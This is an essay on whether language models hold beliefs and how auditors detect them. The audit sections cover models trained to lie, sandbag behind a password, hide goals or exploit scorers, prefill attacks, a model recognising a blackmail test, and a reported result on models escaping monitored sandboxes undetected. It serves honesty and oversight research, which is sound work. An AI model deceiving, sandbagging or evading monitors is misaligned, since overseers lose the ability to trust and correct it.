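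*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a similar separation in activations. When capable models are told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, they answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. One part of the activations, the "value slot", carries the colour in both cases, while a separate routing mechanism selects whose colour the question is about. According to the paper's companion page, exchanging the slot between the two kinds of question moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way in three models, while exchanging the routing moved it at most 16%. The slot therefore seems to hold a colour without any record of whether it is the real one. The experiment shows that a network can keep a content separate from the attitude towards it, but not how weights store facts, because the colours came from the prompt.

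Some standing beliefs are also not stored individually. Most people believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11 and so on, but they presumably don't store each of these beliefs separately. The usual explanation is that such beliefs are implicit, because a person can quickly derive them from something they do store. A model might likewise believe that there are fewer than 11 planets without storing that belief separately.

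A truth reading comes closer to an attitude, since it classifies a whole statement as true or false, but the attitude may not last. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) distinguishes belief from judgement, a passing endorsement of an idea. In one example, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and realises that he will need another route, yet he drives towards the bridge the next morning. Ben sincerely judged that the bridge was closed, but the judgement had not yet changed how he was disposed to act.

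The persuasive prompts in *Believe It or Not* had a similar result. The false claims read as true, yet the models often gave them up when challenged. The reading could still be accurate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, in which case a model that contradicts its earlier statements may be honest both times. The reading would then correctly reflect the model's judgement with the prompt in place, but would be weak evidence of what the model would say without it.

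### Is there any such thing as the belief that p?

The worry that a neural network might contain no beliefs is older than transformers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that ordinary talk of belief commits us to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meaning and cause behaviour and other beliefs.

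Discreteness has two parts. First, a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, there is usually a fact about which beliefs a person used on a given occasion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and he hears that the butler spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and common sense assumes that one of these answers is correct.

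Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, including "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, where a value near 1 meant true and a value near 0 meant false. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16. But every weight helped to encode many sentences, and every judgement used many weights, so they argued that it made no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" had played a part in a particular judgement. When they trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", the weights differed in many places, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the added belief.

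They argued that if networks like this one gave the best account of human memory, beliefs would turn out not to exist, much as chemists concluded that phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, did not exist. They conceded that discovering a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine the argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

Research on storage sites has in effect been looking for such an encoding, and its findings match neither side's description. Elhelo and colleagues could remove a fact from one task while largely sparing other facts, which is much closer to Henry's forgetting than Ramsey and colleagues thought possible in their network. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition needed only a small share of its pieces at each token position, so it also makes sense to say that some parts of a network's memory are in use while others are not. However, nobody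 has shown that each piece stands for a proposition.

However, the components that Elhelo and colleagues found were specific to a task as well as to a fact. Henry's belief about his keys is supposed to be one state that guides what he says, where he looks and what he infers. If a model uses different weights to name a country's language and to judge a statement about it, the model has several states where we would ordinarily expect one. Task-specific storage is therefore evidence against the premise that networks have no discrete parts with recognisable content, but it gives some support to the conclusion that nothing in them matches an ordinary belief. That support is limited because the tasks may also share a store that the ablations missed.

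Ramsey and colleagues rejected the alternative that a belief is a pattern of activation, because beliefs endure and activations do not. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. The same objection applies to treating a truth reading as a standing belief. Dispositions to produce particular activations do endure, but in a distributed network the same weights underlie all of them, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one was causally active on some occasion while another was not.

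Egan accepted that common sense treats beliefs as more or less discrete causes, but denied that discrete parts of a network must realise them. She compared beliefs to the gene responsible for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists can say causes the disease even if its chemical structure is not a distinct unit in any law of biochemistry. Similarly, several sets of task-specific weights might together make up one belief. This would be more convincing if the sets normally changed together, but the editing experiments show that they don't always. RLEdit changed the answers a model generated much more than the answers it chose.

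Egan holds that common-sense psychology places no substantive constraints on how the mind is built. If she is right, Ramsey and colleagues' argument fails, but there is also no guarantee that a belief has a location. A network could believe that Paris is the capital of France even if researchers could not find a particular part of it that was the belief.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

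Herrmann and Levinstein, who had shown that early truth probes failed on negation, later asked when it is useful to treat something inside a model as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A truth direction is an obvious candidate for such a mechanism. A storage site fits less well because it supplies an answer instead of tagging a sentence, but the criteria still help to show what it lacks.

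Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. Truth directions are highly accurate on simple statements. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of Azaria and Mitchell's probes, whose accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations. For storage sites, the nearest equivalent is whether the site produces the right answer. Elhelo and colleagues' components largely passed this test, though only on facts the model already knew well.

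A coherent representation must classify sentences that mean the same thing in the same way, and it must handle logical combinations. If it classifies "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also classify "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Truth directions partly meet this criterion. In later layers they handle negation, and probes trained on simple statements do better than chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Storage sites do worse, since ROME's edits usually hold when the fact is reworded but not when it is stated in reverse. Coherence alone is also not enough to make a representation a belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein had already argued against CCS.

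Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is partly for our benefit, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that we couldn't easily read. Storage sites don't meet this requirement, because researchers have to search for each one separately, and the layer that tracing identifies can change with the wording. Truth directions do much better, although probes trained on facts transfer poorly to counting and to sycophantic answers. A probe that gets negated statements backwards is not uniform either, because reading the same direction with its sign flipped between subjects counts as a different method.

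The last criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of three things to take out in the rain. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made it recommend a newspaper, this would be good evidence of use. Most steering experiments are less demanding. Marks and Tegmark, for example, changed whether a model labelled a translation TRUE, but answers to questions about truth are only one of the things a belief should affect. Schouten and colleagues came closer by showing that steering a premise shifted the probability of the conclusion. Ablation provides stronger evidence that models use storage sites, but so far only within one task at a time.

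Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to linear probes. In large models they found strong accuracy and moderate coherence, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training the probes on diverse data also gave directions that were consistent across subjects. They take these results to support the view that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief. The uniformity finding is the weakest part of the case, because a probe trained on diverse data, like Ying and colleagues' general direction, may combine separate features.

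### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria are for representations, so they suit representationalism, the view that believing something involves having a representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept most of this picture. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true, and that the internal structure is incidental. If an alien settled in the United States, became a tax lawyer and followed football, we would say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever we found in his head.

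Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism counts inner reactions such as surprise among the dispositions that make up a belief, and it allows for cases between believing and not believing. He describes a professor, Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is repeatedly surprised when black students make insightful comments. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. Models edited with RLEdit seem to be in a similar position, since they often generated the new answer without choosing it, and there may be no better description of what they believe than that mixed record.

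The philosopher Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, holds that a system has a belief if attributing it helps us predict what the system will do. For example, we say that someone believes a hurricane may be coming because this makes sense of her boarding up the windows and stocking up on food. Dennett compares beliefs to the equator, which is real even though there is no line on the ground. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for weights or activations that are the belief, though researchers can still study the ones that cause the model's pattern of behavior.

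Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models partly because models offered so little behaviour to interpret. They pointed out that a model cannot collect on a bet and does no long-term planning. Agents built on language models have since weakened the second point. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss a simulated town in which such agents record observations in a text file and use them to plan. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, so it invited other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its file. The belief would then be in text that anyone could read, outside both the weights and the activations.

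Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a hidden role, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

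log odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z)

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. If α is 2.8 and β is 4, for example, the model becomes more likely than not to recommend a test when z passes about 0.33. It recommends the test about 94% of the time when z is 0.5, and 6% of the time when z is 0.2.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from some outputs predicted the others, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explaining 60% to 90% of the variation. For the best models, predictions remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder changed both the area and the way they posed the decision. Weaker models were much less predictable, and adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that describing these models as having beliefs is useful, and it required no access to their activations.

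This evidence concerns particular cases described in a prompt, not stored facts such as the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it can make sense to attribute a belief to one run and not to the underlying model. The test would also fail to detect pretence, because a model that consistently acted as if a patient were healthy would have a low z whatever its activations showed.

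An interpretationist could reply that pretence must show up somewhere in behaviour, or the word describes nothing. But observers see only part of a system's behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept. Such a system can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training and differently later, so the two have different dispositions that the training record does not reveal. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that strange enough beliefs and preferences can make sense of any behaviour. An interpreter therefore needs some standard of what a rational agent would believe before behaviour can count as evidence for one belief over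 another.

### Why a check on one fact tests so little

Egan also pointed out that if Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, he has also forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Beliefs therefore come and go in groups. Holists hold that even the content of a belief depends on the beliefs around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ani, who says that salmon are fish but thinks a fish is any animal on Earth in regular contact with Martians. She uses the same words as everyone else, but it is doubtful that she has the same belief.

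Some philosophers explain the connections between beliefs by comparing a mind to a map. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and its direction to the oasis. Correcting one sentence in a list leaves the others unchanged until someone works out the consequences. Edited models fit neither comparison well. Changing one fact in a model usually doesn't change the facts that follow from it, as in a list. But Nishi and colleagues' toy network represented its entities in rings, much like a map, and edits distorted the rings instead of moving one entity to a new place.

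People don't draw every consequence of their beliefs, so it would be unfair to require a model to do so. It is fairer to compare an implanted belief with the model's other beliefs. If the model normally uses what it knows about a landmark when it plans a route, an edited location should affect the route too. SDF did better than AlphaEdit by this kind of measure, because models trained with SDF often applied an implanted claim in tasks that didn't mention it.

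Beliefs should also respond sensibly to new evidence, and a single answer cannot show whether they do. Suppose two models both estimate that an event happens 70% of the time, one as confidently as if it had seen 10 cases and the other as if it had seen 54. For an ideal observer, ten new cases in which the event does not happen should lower the first estimate to 35% but the second only to 59%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open models and found that the same current estimate could hide different responses to new evidence. After a model was told a rate, its response to evidence depended on which of two questions it was asked, even though both had the same correct answer. With one question, no amount of evidence moved the estimate, while with the other, the stated rate counted for as much as 54 observations.

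The same reasoning applies to a model edited to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. If it still describes the tower as a Seattle landmark and directs visitors to Washington State, the edit has changed one answer and left most of its old beliefs in place. A holist might doubt that the model believes the Space Needle is in Paris.

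## Audit studies: what each kind of location tells an auditor

Most audits don't require a theory of belief, because the auditor only wants to answer a narrower question. The auditor may want to know whether a fact is still in the model after an attempt to remove it, whether the model takes a given statement to be true, whether it asserts something it takes to be false, or whether a change to one belief has carried over to what follows from it. Storage sites, truth directions and behaviour each help with some of these questions, but each can also give an auditor false reassurance.

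### Four questions about a model's beliefs

After a developer tries to remove a dangerous fact from a model, a single prompt that elicits the fact without supplying it proves that the fact is still there, while failed prompts are much weaker evidence that it is gone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. These models were still using the knowledge they denied having, so a fact that doesn't affect the rest of a model's behavior could be harder to find.

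The auditor could also re-examine the weights that recall depended on before the removal. If they still produce the answer, the removal failed. If they don't, the fact may survive in other weights, since Elhelo and colleagues found different components for different tasks. To use a truth probe, the auditor has to write the fact out and compare the probe's reading for that statement with its readings for false alternatives. A clear difference suggests that something remains, but the auditor should try the same statements on a model that never learned the fact, because the true statement may just sound more plausible.

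A truth direction is better than a storage site for checking whether the model takes a statement to be true. A storage site shows only what the model associates with a subject, and the association could be fictional, like Sherlock Holmes's address. The reading from a truth direction may follow a persuasive prompt, a role or common opinion, so it helps to repeat it without the prompt and with the statement negated. An auditor can also ask the model directly if nothing encourages a misleading answer.

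To show that a model lied, an auditor needs to know both its answer and what it believed at the time. If the answer changes when some pressure to lie is removed, that is evidence of a lie. The auditor can also apply a truth probe to the answer, but training or role-play may have changed the probe's reading along with the answer. Finding where the weights store the correct answer would show that the model could have answered correctly, but failing to find it would not show that the false answer was an honest mistake.

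Behaviour is the best evidence of whether a belief has spread, because the auditor can set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. Truth readings for the claim's consequences also help, and they don't always change when the reading for the claim does. Checking the edited weights is the least useful test here, because it confirms only that the edit changed the intended weights.

| Question | Evidence | What it can show | How it can falsely reassure |
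|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fact still in the model? | Storage site | Whether the known recall weights still work | Other weights hold the fact |
| | Truth direction | Whether the fact still reads differently from false alternatives | Unfamiliar wording hides the difference |
| | Behaviour | That the fact remains, if any prompt brings it out | Nobody tried the right prompt |
| Does the model take a statement to be true? | Storage site | What the model associates with the subject | The model treats the association as fiction |
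| | Truth direction | How the model classifies the statement in this context | The reading follows a prompt, a role or common opinion |
| | Behaviour | Whether the model affirms and uses the statement | The model is pretending |
| Does it assert what it takes to be false? | Storage site | Whether the model could have answered correctly | The auditor finds no site and assumes ignorance |
| | Truth direction | Whether the model's own answer reads as false | The reading shifted along with the answer |
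| | Behaviour | Whether the answer changes when the pressure is gone | The model maintains the lie everywhere |
| Has a changed belief spread? | Storage site | Whether the edit changed its target | The auditor mistakes a successful edit for a changed belief |
| | Truth direction | Whether consequences read as true and their negations as false | The consequences already sounded plausible |
| | Behaviour | Whether the model acts on the belief in other tasks | The auditor tests only obvious consequences |

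### Models that answer wrongly on cue

To measure how well a probe detects false assertions, researchers need models whose beliefs they think they know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to create such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers.

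Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name in the prompt was Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it was Bob. In one set, when the prompt named Bob, the model accepted a sum only if the first digit of the total was one too high, so it would call 34 + 25 = 69 true.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to read either one. Under Bob's name, the two come apart. They scored each probe by

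share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. The best probe, a logistic regression that compared the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. At that level, the probe would still incorrectly rank the false statement above the true one in roughly one pair in five.

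The results depended on both the labels and the layer. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it used all the examples, including Bob's. Probes in the middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while those in later layers were less predictable.

They also built a detector that needed no examples of false answers. It recorded the probe outputs in every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern of outputs. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An auditor would still have to find out why a flagged case was unusual.

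These results show that a model can output a wrong answer while its activations still carry the right one. But the training made this likely, because every model still needed the right answer to respond correctly for Alice, and the fine-tuning made only small changes to weights that already encoded the subject. A model that no longer needed the right answer might stop representing it.

### Anthropic's tests on dishonest models

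Researchers at Anthropic later compared many more techniques on more varied kinds of dishonesty. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used five settings:

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a question wrongly if the user seems to want to cause harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
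| Password Lock | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 does badly on mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the same problems with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 follows an encrypted instruction but denies knowing of any | It carries out the instruction |
| Auditing game | A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 exploits flaws in the systems that score its answers, and denies having this goal | Some unusual prompts bring out signs of the goal |
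| MASK | Sonnet 3.7 makes false statements in a role that encourages them | It answers truthfully outside the role |

The researchers ruled out any technique that needed labelled examples from these settings, because an auditor looking for unknown lies would not have any. Training on unrelated examples of honest replies raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The model with the hidden goal was the most resistant.

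One simple way to detect lies is to show a model a transcript of its own answer in a new conversation and ask whether it contains anything false. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when using a version of the model that had also received honesty training.

Linear probes did worse in early tests on Haiku 3.5. In earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on replies to instructions to be honest or dishonest detected lies told in role-play with an AUROC of 0.964. A similar probe in Haiku 3.5 scored only 0.70. The best of many configurations, which read only the last token, scored 0.82. The probes also transferred poorly to the model with the hidden goal. Wang and colleagues then stopped working on them, so there is no average over all five settings to compare with the 0.82 for asking the model.

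This is evidence against relying on a standard probe in a new model, but not against truth directions in general. The probes were trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, whereas Marks and Tegmark's were trained on plain true and false statements. Wang and colleagues also caution that some of the techniques might work with more development. Their best detector for Harm Pressure used the activations of a feature in Haiku 3.5 that responds to correct multiple-choice answers, and it classified every case correctly. That feature would be little use for detecting a hidden goal, so an auditor might do better with several specialised readings than with one general lie detector.

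Another reason simply asking worked was how the experimenters had trained the models. Three of the five had learned to lie, but none had learned to defend its lies when questioned in a different context. Asking would not work on a model that had learned to do so.

For the model with the hidden goal, asking four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as asking once with the best intervention. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of producing an honest answer, for example, four attempts would produce at least one 76% of the time. But the auditor would still need a way to tell which answer was honest.

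### How to validate a detector

A lie detector's score depends on labels, which depend on what the experimenters think the model believes. This is hard to determine for the password-locked model. Without the password, it may know that its solutions are wrong, be confused, or have different beliefs in different contexts. When Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, it admitted an error in that message after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. They consider the overall evidence that the model knows its solutions are wrong to be significant but not definitive.

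Smith and colleagues argue that this problem affects research on deception detectors in general. To label a reply deceptive, an experimenter has to know what the model believed when it gave that reply. Experimenters usually ask the same question without any pressure to lie and assume that the belief is the same in both contexts. If the context changed the belief, a detector that correctly raised no alarm would be scored as missing a lie.

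They give an example in which this may have happened. When a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept that identity under most questioning. A prompt telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned role when told it could stop role-playing. So two prompts may both get a model to say something false about itself, while only one changes what it believes.

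Implanting a known belief doesn't avoid the problem, because the experimenter has to check that the training worked, using the same tests of belief depth as for any other belief. If the experimenter also trains the model to hide the belief, they can't confirm it by asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it asserts. One example is the model that adapted its replies to a female user, because those replies are evidence of the belief it denied. But this limits researchers to beliefs with visible effects.

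Researchers could also use a model's written reasoning to label its lies. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But every lie labelled this way comes with a written admission, so a detector trained on these lies might learn to recognise the admission and miss lies without one.

Even with perfect labels, there may be nothing for a probe to find, because a model's lies might have no shared internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a tactic in a chess program. The program may often play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, even though no component represents the attack.

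Their argument is strongest for strategic deception, which involves goals as well as beliefs. By their standard, a model that has learned to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears may be following a trained response without aiming to mislead anyone. The quirky models therefore test whether a probe can recover a correct answer, not whether it can detect deception. The labels are much more reliable for that narrower test. If a model solves a problem correctly in all 20 attempts under neutral conditions, it can almost certainly work out the answer, though it may not have done so when it answered wrongly.

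The definition of a lie can affect a probe's score. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model generally knows it to be false, even if the model was temporarily confused. In that case the activations might not represent the statement as false, and a probe that read them accurately would be marked wrong.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

If lies are hard to detect, a developer might prefer to train a model to report its beliefs honestly. Friedl and colleagues' proof that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee this rests on several assumptions. In their model, each question asks for the value of a variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An answer y is honest if the system's own model of the world, A, makes it at least as probable as every alternative y′:

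Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations)

They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is right about what it observes. The developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be correct. They also assume that the training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that earn the maximum reward in training, so it might produce any of them.

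Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes during training. One system reports its own assessment of the code, while another predicts the engineer's label. Both earn the maximum reward, so training may produce either one. If they later assess code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first system reports the flaw and the second calls the code correct. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the theorem implies that every fully capable system will learn to reproduce the engineer's judgements, including the mistakes.

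The result for a perfect evaluator shows that training *may* produce a dishonest system, but not how likely this is. Training may favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and the theorem does not cover a method that reliably favoured honest ones. It also does not cover feedback based on a model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. They also proved that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answer and the true answer are the same, so rewarding true answers encourages honesty on questions that an evaluator can check.

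The theorem is about training a system to answer questions, but a similar ambiguity affects truth probes because their training labels usually don't distinguish truth from common belief. Mallen and colleagues' test is partly reassuring because they trained their probe only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. But the hard sums, for example, were sums with larger numbers, and the correct answers were known. The test doesn't show how a probe would classify answers to a question that nearly everyone gets wrong.

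### Limits on what an auditor can search for

Looking for storage sites takes a lot of work. Elhelo and colleagues searched for components separately for each fact and each task, so covering 1,000 facts in six tasks would take 6,000 searches. The results might not apply to the next version of the model. An auditor needs to train a truth probe only once for a given model, and can then apply it to any statement in a single run.

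But the auditor has to think of the statement to test, and few would have thought of the implanted claim that human reviewers ignore any code after a certain comment.

Some methods get the content from inside the network instead. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it by translating the model's activations into vocabulary words and by breaking the activations down into interpretable features. Methods that used only the model's outputs also worked.

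*MechELK* (2026) combines several existing techniques. It locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out accidental correlations, and then steers the model to reveal the knowledge. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. An auditor would also want to know how often the method reports hidden knowledge in a model that has none.

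False alarms matter even more when an auditor searches many conversations. Most of Wang and colleagues' lie detectors flagged about 5% of ordinary replies, some of which did contain errors. At that rate, an auditor would have 50,000 replies to review out of every million.

### Reading activations before release

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it read activations using a method that doesn't require the auditor to supply a statement. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a greater reward, so the description has to preserve information about the activation.

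The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its output never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of those evaluations its output almost never mentioned this. Good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

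Training rewards the descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not for being accurate. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that they can contain false claims and depend on the layer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They describe the model as believing that it was being evaluated, but a description that mentions a test is stronger evidence that the network represented the possibility of a test than that it believed it was in one.

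Auditors have more reason to develop such methods as other evidence becomes less reliable. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on how AI systems might become harder to audit, based partly on 25 expert interviews. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

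*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The article also reports that AISI asked models to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. In the remaining runs, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

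Models have also become better at controlling the reasoning they do write. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) gives the loss of visible reasoning as a reason to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations.

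The same change will make those methods harder to validate. A model's written admission that it intends to deceive is one of the clearest labels for testing a probe, and researchers will have fewer of these labels if models deceive without writing anything down.
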